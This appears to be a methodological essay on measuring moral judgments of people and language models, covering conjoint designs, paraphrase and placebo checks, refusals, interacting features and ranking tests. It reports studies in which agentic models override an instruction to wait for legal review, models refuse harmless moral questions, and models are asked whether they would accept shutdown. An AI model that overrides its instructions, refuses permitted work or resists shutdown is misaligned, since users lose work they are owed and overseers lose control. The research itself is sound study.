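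Asking the model to reason at length did not solve the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and on average 19.4% of their verdicts changed.

### Making paraphrase a feature

If each level of a feature appears in only one wording, the feature's weight includes the effect of that wording. A researcher can avoid this by crossing the features with several paraphrases of the scenario and estimating the weight under each one. The average of these estimates gives the feature's weight, and their spread shows how much the wording matters.

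Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, used three situations in which a model acts as an agent. In one, a chemical leak is developing at a factory, and the model has been told to wait for legal review although the evidence calls for immediate action. Each situation had five paraphrases and five levels of a morally relevant quantity, such as the harm the leak would do. Each also had a version that left the choice open, one that made acting clearly right and one that made it clearly wrong.

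The effect of wording was measured separately at each level of harm. Suppose that at one level the model intervenes in 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of runs with the five paraphrases, with 100 runs per paraphrase. The variance of these rates is 0.025. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.4 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.0024, where 0.4 is the mean rate. Subtracting this leaves 0.0226, so the wording itself accounts for a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

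In the most extreme case among nine recent models, Libert and colleagues found a gap of 99 points between paraphrases at the same level of harm. Depending on which of those wordings it used, a study would have reported that the model almost always or almost never takes the action. This gap is the largest of many comparisons, so it shows what can happen more than what usually does. Three situations are also too few to show how often wording matters this much.

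Their design took 3,500 runs per model for each situation, including 1,000 for the versions with a clearly right answer. Most of the runs came from repeating every combination 100 times, not from the paraphrases. Spreading 500 runs over five wordings takes no more compute than 500 runs of one wording, though it adds the work of writing the texts and checking that they describe the same facts. The wordings must also differ enough to represent the ways people might describe the situation. Five paraphrases written by the same model may share a style, which would make the spread between them too small.

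### Adding a feature that should not matter

A study of moral verdicts can vary a detail with no moral relevance, such as the day of the week, as a placebo. The detail's weight should be near zero. If changing Tuesday to Thursday moves the verdict by 5 points, a weight of 5 points on age is not good evidence that the judge cares about age.

The choice of comparison matters in this kind of check. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Andrew Shaw and colleagues placed unrelated events before the dilemmas, some pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral, such as getting ready for work. A control condition had no such event. They ran each choice between two actions in both orders and averaged the results, so position bias could not produce the differences between conditions.

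In scenarios with a clearly right answer, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would follow the moral rule by more than 30 points compared with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, the largest drop for any model was only a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop came from having any extra text before the scenario. In another test, unpleasant passages made Qwen3 4B over 20 points more likely to call an action wrong compared with no passage, and over 15 points more likely compared with neutral passages. Comparing only with no passage would have hidden this difference between the two models.

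A placebo feature is easy to add to a conjoint design, because the computer can draw it along with the other features without adding any questions. Position can also serve as a placebo. Once the dilemmas are balanced, the researcher can estimate how much more often the judge picks the first option and compare the other weights with that difference. GPT-4's lean of 0.29 toward "Case 2" was larger than the human weight of 0.2 on fitness. However, a placebo weight near zero doesn't guarantee stable answers, since changes in opposite directions can cancel. It is also little evidence about the effects of wording that doesn't resemble the placebo.

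### What the fixes cost

Randomising the order of the options takes one line of code and no additional questions. Asking every question in both orders doubles the number of answers needed, but shows which individual verdicts depend on order. Running every dilemma in many formats requires far more answers. With 16 formats and 50,000 dilemmas, Oh and Demberg needed 800,000 answers per model. They tested only the open models in all the formats, and had already limited GPT-4 to 10,000 dilemmas because of its price.

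Drawing a format at random for each dilemma takes fewer queries than running every dilemma in every format, and the weights still do not depend on one prompt. With 50,000 dilemmas, each of the 16 formats would appear about 3,100 times, and the weights would be averages over all of them. The researcher could still estimate the weights separately for each label set or wording, though less precisely, but could no longer see whether the verdict on a particular dilemma changes between formats. The average also depends on which formats are in the list. If the model mostly answers by position in half of them, every weight will shrink toward zero, so it is worth testing each format on questions with an obvious answer before including it.

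## Refusals and forced choices

Asking "Case 1 or Case 2?" assumes that the judge prefers one case and that no third answer would express the judge's view better. The judge might instead think that a victim's gender should not count, or that nobody should program a car to choose between victims. A language model may also decline to answer, which leaves a gap in the data.

Forcing a choice distorts the results only a little if judges without a preference pick at random, but it distorts them more if those judges share a slight lean. Suppose 100 people all think that cars should ignore gender, but 88 of them spare the woman when forced to choose. The weight of being a woman is then 0.76, although none of them wants cars to favour women.

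### The equal-treatment objection

Bigman and Gray (2020) raised this objection to the Moral Machine in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat eight of the Moral Machine's nine features, leaving out humans versus pets. About half, chosen at random, had to pick a side, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

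Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was also the most common answer on every other feature except group size. The forced answers went in the same direction as the Moral Machine's, but the preference for saving women was stronger. The 87.7% corresponds to a weight of 0.75, whereas gender ranked only seventh of nine features in the Moral Machine. Asking about gender alone, as a general policy, may have made it more prominent than in the crash scenes.

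The third option did not mention killing, which could have made it more appealing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran another experiment with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

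In a third experiment, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only structural features, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. This is weak evidence about any single feature, because someone who objected only to favouring the rich would also have picked the first car.

### The reply and a later test

Awad and colleagues (2020) replied that the wording still favoured equality, because a car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as one that should "indiscriminately kill" them. Between Bigman and Gray's first two experiments, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the first experiment used roughly representative samples and the second used an online convenience sample.

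Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who thought age should not count could have ignored it and decided on something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the weight of age would have been near zero. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that people do not reliably do this. Nearly everyone in one random group wanted cars to ignore gender, yet almost nine in ten people in the other group, who had to choose, saved the women. But the options in the forced question differed only in gender, so anyone who ignored it would have had to guess.

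The reply included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors could open a page with one slider per feature, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. For species, group size, age and legal crossing, people mostly favoured the same side as in the dilemmas. People had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the status slider to equal treatment.

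Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. This may have pulled the final positions toward those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only people who had moved a given slider, but those people had also started from the estimate.

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) points out that "treat them equally" does not specify what a car should do. It replaces that option with three rules that ignore personal features: take no action, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of 102 people answered nine questions, one for each combination of rule and dilemma. They chose the neutral rule 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. The table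 compares the results by feature.

| Feature | Chose to ignore it, Bigman and Gray's second experiment | Chose a neutral rule, Paulo and colleagues | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not tested | Equal |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favours the young |

Evidence from both sides shows that most people do not want gender, fitness or status to count, so the Moral Machine weights for these features show which way people lean when they have to pick. The dispute is about age. In Bigman and Gray's first experiment, 77.3% of participants wanted cars to ignore age, but most of Paulo and colleagues' participants would save the young. The weight of age therefore probably reflects a view that many people hold, though how many depends on how the alternative is worded.

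### Neutral options for language models

Adding a neutral option can make a model's apparent preferences disappear. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it valued people from some countries above people from others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with forced choices. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

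A model that picks a middle option may value the lives equally, or it may pick that option whatever the question. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could choose to benefit themselves, benefit someone else or take a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so the researchers removed it. If they had kept it, every feature would have had a weight of zero.

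In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of allowing neutral answers. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. They discarded these, ranked the values by the remaining answers, and compared the ranking with one based on forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas.

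For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract comparisons, and about 0.2 when it had to choose a side. Forcing a choice had apparently mixed weak preferences with strong ones. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained.

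### Dilemmas with four options

A third answer can also be a different course of action. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, compared two-option and four-option versions of 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. The four-option versions added a compromise that kept part of each side's aim and an option that reframed the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options had overlooked. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma.

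The compromise was the most popular option overall among people and most models. People chose one of the new options about equally often whether other people or GPT-5 had written them (60.4% and 62.2% of the time). The models chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause of the models' difference. If it is, a study that uses a model to write its third options could make other models look much more inclined to compromise than they are.

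In Choi and colleagues' study, models agreed with people only modestly more than chance would predict, whether people chose a new option or an original one. The paper reports much higher agreement when people chose a new option, averaging 65% to 69%, than when they chose an original one, averaging about 50%. But models picked new options about 60% of the time overall, so chance agreement would be about 60% for new options and 40% for original ones.

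Adding a compromise also removes information, because a judge who takes it does not reveal which aim they would give up if forced to choose. Conjoint studies are usually designed to measure that trade-off. A researcher can get both kinds of information by giving a model the versions with and without the compromise in separate conversations.

### How often models refuse

In his 2023 tests, Takemoto counted an answer as valid if the model clearly chose one of the two cases. About 95% of answers were valid for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, almost 100% for PaLM 2 and about 80% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out. For the other models, he discarded the invalid answers and computed the weights from the rest.

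Recent studies of moral questions mostly report few refusals. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), every model gave valid yes-or-no answers more than 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), in which six models rated acceptability from 1 to 5, reports refusals in 1.29% of planned answers.

A low average refusal rate can hide refusals that cluster in a few dilemmas. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the rate was 4.30%, but most of the refusals concerned two of the 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception, and in 118 of its 121 flagged answers it discussed the dilemma but declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale.

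Some current models refuse far more often on other subjects. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Jason Hung (2026) asked eight models about their own preferences, such as whether they would accept being shut down. GPT-5.6 Sol gave usable answers 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3% of the time. Claude refused outright in 18.4% of cases, and most of its other unusable answers were in the wrong format. Usability also varied by question type. Across all models, 92.3% of answers were usable when the question offered a scale with verbal descriptions, but only 71.9% when it asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes.

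Wording can also trigger refusals. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined a finding that GPT-4o was less willing than a reasoning model to sacrifice one person to save five. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. It said yes 100% of the time when Himmelreich described the scenario, and 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

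Discarding the unclear answers to the original prompt would have made GPT-4o look undecided, because somewhat under half of the remaining answers were yes. Himmelreich concludes that researchers should analyse refusals instead of excluding them, and that a refusal is not evidence of a moral stance.

Refusals can also affect which models researchers test. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, chosen partly because they usually gave a clear answer. Its findings about personas may not hold for models that refuse more often.

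### How discarded answers bias a weight

Suppose a model would spare the young in 60 of 100 dilemmas and the old in 40, a gap of 0.20, but it refuses to answer half of the dilemmas in which it would have spared the old. The researcher sees 60 answers for the young and 20 for the old, or 75% and 25%, and reports a gap of 0.50.

The bias depends on how unevenly the refusals are split between the two kinds of dilemma. If the model refused half of each kind, 30 and 20 answers would remain, and the gap would still be 0.20. The researcher cannot check directly how the refusals are split, because nobody sees which group the model would have spared in the dilemmas it refused.

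### Keeping the refusals in the analysis

The simplest remedy is to count refusal as a third outcome. In the example, the model spares the young in 60% of dilemmas, spares the old in 20% and refuses to choose in 20%. The researcher can also estimate how each feature affects refusal, such as whether a larger old group makes the model refuse more often. Because this comparison includes every dilemma, random drawing still protects it from confounding.

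A researcher can also calculate the lowest and highest weights that the missing answers allow. If v is the share of valid answers and g is the gap among them, the full gap must lie between

v · g − (1 − v) and v · g + (1 − v)

The lower limit assumes that every refusal would have been a choice for the old, and the upper limit that every refusal would have been a choice for the young. In the example, v = 0.8 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.20 and 0.60, and the true gap is at the lower end. The limits are 0.10 apart when 95% of answers are valid and 0.73 apart when 63.3% are.

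Llama 2 slightly preferred men in Takemoto's study. If its weight was −0.1 and it refused 20% of the gender dilemmas, the weight over all the dilemmas could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.12, so the preference could run in either direction. This calculation assumes that the model had an unstated choice in each dilemma it refused. If it had no such choice, the share of refusals is the result to report.

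Answer probabilities can sometimes recover the choice a refusal hides. Before writing each word, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "1" and "2" after "Case". The researcher can divide the probability of each valid answer by the sum of the two and average the results over all dilemmas, so that a dilemma the model usually refuses counts as much as any other. If the model in the example always leans toward the old in 40 dilemmas and refuses them half the time, this method gives the correct gap of 0.20.

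The method fails if refusal depends on the answer within a single dilemma. Suppose that in every dilemma the model has a 60% chance of answering for the young, a 20% chance of answering for the old, and a 20% chance of refusing when it would otherwise have answered for the old. Dividing 60% by the sum of the two answer probabilities gives 75% for the young, the same bias as before. Not all providers release these probabilities, but a researcher can approximate them by posing each dilemma many times.

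Rating scales avoid the forced choice because a judge scores each option separately and can give both the same score. But models' separate ratings tend to cluster near neutral. When Khan and colleagues had models assess cover letters, comparisons between two letters produced more varied and more extreme scores than separate ratings did.

Ratings and choices can rank outcomes differently. Hung asked about the same 15 outcomes in several formats, including forced choices and two scales, one numerical and one verbal, that measured how much of a drawback the models would accept to earn points. Averaged over the models, the forced-choice ranking had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical scale's ranking and −0.29 with the verbal scale's. Hung could not fully rule out that a scoring error in the verbal scale caused the negative correlation, but such an error would not explain the near-zero correlation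 with the numerical scale.

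## Features that interact

An average weight can't show whether one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose two judges each give many verdicts on the four stories that cross personal force with harm as a means. The table shows how often they approve:

| | Neither feature | Harm is a means | Personal force | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Judge 2** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

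Force lowers Judge 1's approval by 0.4 when the harm is a means and not at all when it is a side effect, so its average effect is −0.2. Force lowers Judge 2's approval by 0.2 in both cases, which again averages −0.2. Harm as a means also has the same average effect for both judges, so a study that reported only average weights would describe them identically.

The interaction, the difference between those gaps, is −0.4 for Judge 1 and 0 for Judge 2. Adding the average weights to each judge's overall approval rate gives the correct verdict rate for every story for Judge 2. For Judge 1 it gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, each of which is off by 0.1.

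Some interactions depend on the scale. If each feature cuts a judge's approval rate by a quarter, the rate might be 0.8 with neither feature, 0.6 with either one and 0.45 with both. That is an interaction of 5 percentage points, but there is none on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. Rescaling can't remove Judge 1's interaction, because the three equal rates stay equal on any scale and the fourth stays different.

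### Kagan's objection to arguing from one pair

Philosophers often test a moral distinction with two cases that differ in nothing else. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the best-known example, which James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels's argument runs as follows:

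1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's conduct is no worse than Jones's.
3. If the difference between killing and letting die mattered in itself, it would make a moral difference in every pair of cases that were otherwise alike.
4. So killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and when a typical killing is worse, other features must be responsible.

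Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejected the third premise. The premise holds only if an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features, which Kagan called the Additive Assumption. If the status is a + b + c, changing b by a fixed amount changes the total by that amount whatever a and c are, so one pair of cases shows the feature's effect in every case. Without the assumption, a pair shows only the feature's effect in that setting. A philosopher who tested Judge 1 on two stories where the harm is a side effect would find that force made no difference, and by the third premise would conclude that it never does.

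Kagan pointed out that other pairs of cases give the opposite result. Woollard describes one in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, in which a rescue worker is driving two injured people to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling toward a third person, Charlie, and the two will die if the worker stops to save him. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and the only way through is to push it onto Charlie. Driving on seems permissible, but pushing the boulder does not. If one pair could settle the question, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why the features' contributions should add up rather than, for instance, multiply.

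Relying on people's reactions to such a pair is also a problem because a man who would let a child drown for an inheritance is so repellent that people may be unable to notice any smaller difference. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines that taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. A conjoint study has the same problem when one feature is so strong that it determines nearly every choice.

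Other philosophers reject the earlier premises. Scott Hill argues that the two cases also differ in the options available, because Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, whereas Smith never had the option of letting him die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill adds that since different pairs produce conflicting intuitions, at least one intuition must be mistaken, and someone has to explain which and why.

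Warren Quinn replied that killing is harder to *justify* than letting die, but that this doesn't imply an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. For example, the police need less justification than a private citizen to enter someone's home, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a private citizen. In a questionnaire, a feature could therefore strongly affect judges' ratings of whether an act is permissible without affecting their ratings of how much blame the agent deserves.

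Kamm's Principle of Contextual Interaction, her alternative to the Additive Assumption, allows a feature's effect to vary with its context. Judge 1 treats personal force this way.

### How additive weights can be defended

The strongest defence of adding weights is that the objection applies only to a careless way of adding them. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) considers the Kant-inspired view that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. No single value for happiness fits both people, which seems to count against adding. But the claims "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, since each rules out that she is neither, so adding their values counts the shared part twice.

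Brown shows that almost any evaluation of whole situations can be written as a sum once the parts are defined so that they don't overlap. Similarly, Judge 1's weights add up perfectly if we treat "personal force used as a means" as a feature of its own, with a weight of −0.4, and give the other two features no weight.

This keeps the weights additive, but it doesn't justify a general conclusion from one pair of cases. A researcher who knows how much force counts when used as a means can't infer how much it counts in other stories, and so still has to test each combination. Brown accepts this and suggests that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for the mistake Kagan identified.

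Schwarz also defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, and starts from things that have value in themselves, such as freedom from pain. On that view, an interaction between two features could mean that a researcher has varied the wrong ones. Personal force and harm as a means, for example, might matter only because together they signal something more basic, such as treating a person as an object. The position is coherent, but it gives a researcher no way to recognise the basic features in advance.

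### Interactions in people's verdicts

Greene and colleagues' trolley experiment, in which only the deliberate push got clearly lower ratings, produced a pattern like Judge 1's. To see whether it held outside trolley stories, Greene and colleagues also reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas that Cushman, Young and Hauser had collected. The scale ran from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory):

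| | Harm is a means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal force** | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| **Personal force** | 2.92 | 4.53 |

Personal force lowered the average rating by 0.66 points when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, ratings were 0.28 points higher with force, but that difference could be due to chance. The average effect of force was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so researchers who reported only average weights would have concluded that personal force doesn't matter.

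The two sets of results differ on harm as a means. In the trolley experiment, it made no reliable difference unless the agent also used force. In the 19 dilemmas, it lowered ratings by 0.67 points without force and by 1.61 points with force. Hauser and colleagues had found a difference between Ned and Oscar, which Greene and colleagues attributed to wording, because Ned's story called the man himself a "heavy object". Wording may explain that result, but the reanalysis suggests that people object to harm as a means even without force, and object more with force.

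Neither study is conclusive. The reanalysis compares groups of only three to six stories, which differ in plot as well as in the two features. In the trolley experiment, Joe pushes the man aside to reach a switch. Greene and colleagues concede that the push is necessary but the harm, strictly speaking, is not. The man's death would therefore fail the deletion test for a means, so the interaction may concern deliberate pushing rather than harm as a means. The published statistics for the average effect of force in that experiment are also inconsistent, since a test value of 4.85 corresponds to a probability of about 0.03, not the printed 0.29.

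In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) searched for interactions on a much larger scale, using 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. They began with a logistic choice model that gave each of the 20 character types a value, added up the values on each side, and applied fixed penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It correctly predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions. A neural network that could combine the same information in any way predicted 76.8%.

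The network's small advantage came from recognisable cases. In some dilemmas, the car could stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and jaywalking together exceeded the difference in value between the person and the animal. For one such dilemma, the model predicted that 70% of people would let the person die, but 30% of the 2,541 people who judged it did. People seem to have followed a rule that humans come before animals, whatever the other features were.

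Agrawal and colleagues found these cases by comparing the simple model with the network instead of with the raw answers. The largest gap between the simple model and the raw answers was in a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so, which suggests that the 99.4% was an error in the data. The network predicted 17% for this dilemma.

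They then added rules to the simple model over four rounds, including combinations of two and three features, until it predicted as well as the network. Three preregistered experiments tested effects that this process had suggested:

- People saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other humans over dogs.
- Adding one adult to both sides of a choice between a child and an old person should change nothing if values add up. It usually changed nothing, but when the child's side was crossing illegally, the added adult made people less willing to save that side. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted were statistically significant.
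- When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people treated her or him as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. They treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost like a jaywalker.

Even so, ignoring these interactions lowered the simple model's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Predicting the verdict on each dilemma from the answers people had given to it would have been right only 80.4% of the time. Additive weights can therefore describe most verdicts well and still be badly wrong about particular kinds of case.

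### Estimating interactions

The usual method is to add a column to the regression that is 1 only when both features are present:

approve = β₀ + β₁ · force + β₂ · means + β₃ · (force × means) + error

The coefficients are 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.4 for Judge 1, and 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and 0 for Judge 2. In this equation β₁ is the effect of force when the harm is a side effect, and no longer the average effect. Concluding from Judge 1's β₁ of 0 that force doesn't matter would be the same mistake the philosopher made with one pair of cases.

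Interactions take more data to detect than average effects because, with equal numbers of answers in the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either feature's average effect. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many answers to detect, and one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with two levels each have 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 possible interactions in all. Even if none of the 45 pairs interacted, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues counted more than 11,000 three-way interactions in their data.

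Conjoint studies can use the *average marginal interaction effect* (AMIE), which is the effect of changing two features together, averaged over all the other features, minus the AMCE of each. Relative to the story with neither feature, adding only force leaves Judge 1's approval unchanged, and the AMCE of force is −0.2, so the AMIE is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. The AMIE for harm as a means alone is also 0.2. For both features together it is −0.4 − (−0.2 − 0.2) = 0, even though the judge reacts strongly to that combination. A single AMIE of zero is therefore no evidence that two features don't interact, and the test is whether the AMIEs differ from one another. Their differences don't depend on which levels serve as the reference, whereas the coefficients on product columns do when features have three or more levels.

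A flexible prediction model, such as Agrawal and colleagues' neural network, doesn't require the researcher to list the interactions beforehand. If it predicts new verdicts no better than the additive model, the additive model is probably missing little. The comparison needs a lot of data, because the network did worse than the simple models on small samples. Enough data is easier to collect from a language model, which can answer as many dilemmas as the budget allows.

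*Fractional designs*, which test only a planned subset of the combinations, need fewer stories but cause *aliasing*, the confounding of one effect with another. Suppose a researcher wants to test a third feature, whether the agent benefits, with four stories instead of eight. The agent could benefit in the stories with both of the original features or neither, and not in the stories with just one. If Judge 1 ignores the benefit, the approval rates are still 0.4 and 0.8 for the stories with a benefit and 0.8 and 0.8 for those without. The averages are 0.6 and 0.8, so the benefit appears to lower approval by 0.2, but this difference comes entirely from the interaction between force and means.

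Testing a larger fraction of the possible stories can separate every average effect and two-way interaction from the others. For ten two-level features, a well-chosen set of 128 of the 1,024 possible stories is enough. The estimates can still include interactions among three or more features.

### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

A judge can still rank profiles when features interact inside a profile, as they do for Judge 1. Some of the rules that Agrawal and colleagues added cause more trouble because they depend on both sides. A person gains from the rule about humans and animals only when the other side consists of animals. The person's value therefore depends on who is on the other side, and a judge could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

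A set of choices without such cycles is called *transitive*. The logistic choice model and any exchange rate calculated from it require transitivity, because the model gives each profile a single value. The AMCE doesn't, because it only averages choices.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this on five models. They used one-sentence descriptions of acts that violate one of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. Each prompt gave the model two acts and asked it to answer "1" or "2" for the morally worse one. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of acts, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" rather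 than sampling answers.

| What the choices had to fit | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking that agrees with the likelier choice in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking that the model follows with at least 90% probability in every pair | 8 |
| A random draw from a mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the 90% test, and for ten of the 36. The logistic choice model is one way of drawing rankings at random, so it could fit at most 13 of the 60 sets exactly.

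The models' choices across the 21 pairs fit a single ranking 60% of the time, compared with about 0.24% if each pair were decided by a coin toss. Part of this order may come from the acts themselves, because human raters considered the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every set. The tests are also strict, since a set fails if even one pair leans slightly the wrong way.

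Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked harm to someone's physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. A position bias could produce this even in a model with a stable underlying ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can create a ranking out of nothing, as in this example with three acts and two sets of choices:

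| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B worse than C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A worse than C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In set 1, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Set 2 has the reverse cycle. In the average, A ranks worst, then B, then C.

Wasson and colleagues call such a ranking an artifact of averaging. That description fits averages over sets of different severity, but averaging over the two orders is the standard way to cancel a position bias. Testing each severity set after averaging only its two orders would show how many of the failures come from position and how many from the lack of a ranking. The researchers also had to switch off the models' extended reasoning to read the probabilities, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

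Sauter and Schirmer made one edit at a time, so they couldn't test whether, say, family ties count for more when the benefits are large. But across the 22 models they compared, those that rarely broke moral rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as far, in percentage points, as those that often did. This is some evidence that the effects of context are additive, though it doesn't show that the effects of two edits would add up within one model.

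## The mix of scenarios and the comparison between judges

An AMCE depends on the mix of dilemmas as well as on the judge, so a researcher can change a judge's AMCE just by changing the mix.

A hypothetical judge always saves the larger group, or the younger one if the groups are the same size. If the groups are also the same age, the judge tosses a coin. Each group in the study is equally likely to be young or old, independently of the other group.

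Age matters to this judge only when the groups are the same size. In those dilemmas a young group faces an old rival half the time and always wins, and faces another young group half the time and wins half of those. It therefore wins 75% of equal-sized dilemmas and an old group wins 25%, a gap of 0.50. In every other dilemma the gap is zero, so the AMCE of youth is 0.50 times the share of dilemmas with equal groups:

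| Groups in the design | Share of dilemmas with equal sizes | AMCE of youth |
|---|---|---|
| One to five people, all sizes equally likely | 1/5 | 0.10 |
| One or two people, equally likely | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Always equal in size | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always equal in size, one young and one old | 1 | 1.00 |

The last row resembles the Moral Machine's age dilemmas. A researcher using the first design would call age a minor consideration, and one using the last would call it decisive, even though the judge followed the same rule in both.

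Economists call such a rule lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. PoliSciData's *Why Party Trumps Gender and Race in Voter Choice* summarises work by Simon Calmar Andersen and Morten Hjortskov, who propose that American voters look first at a candidate's party and consider gender and race only if party does not settle the choice. This would help explain why earlier studies found consistently strong effects of party but mixed effects of gender and race. For such voters, gender would have no effect on choices between candidates from different parties, but could decide many choices between candidates from the same party.

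### Choosing a realistic mix

Most conjoint studies give every level of a feature the same probability. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% did so, while fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice. De la Cuesta and colleagues call the resulting estimate the uniform AMCE and contrast it with the population AMCE, which averages over the profiles in a target population, such as real politicians.

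The gap between the two is a sum over all combinations of the other features. For each combination, it multiplies two numbers:

(effect of the feature in this combination − its effect in a baseline combination) × (the combination's share of the target population − its share of the uniform design)

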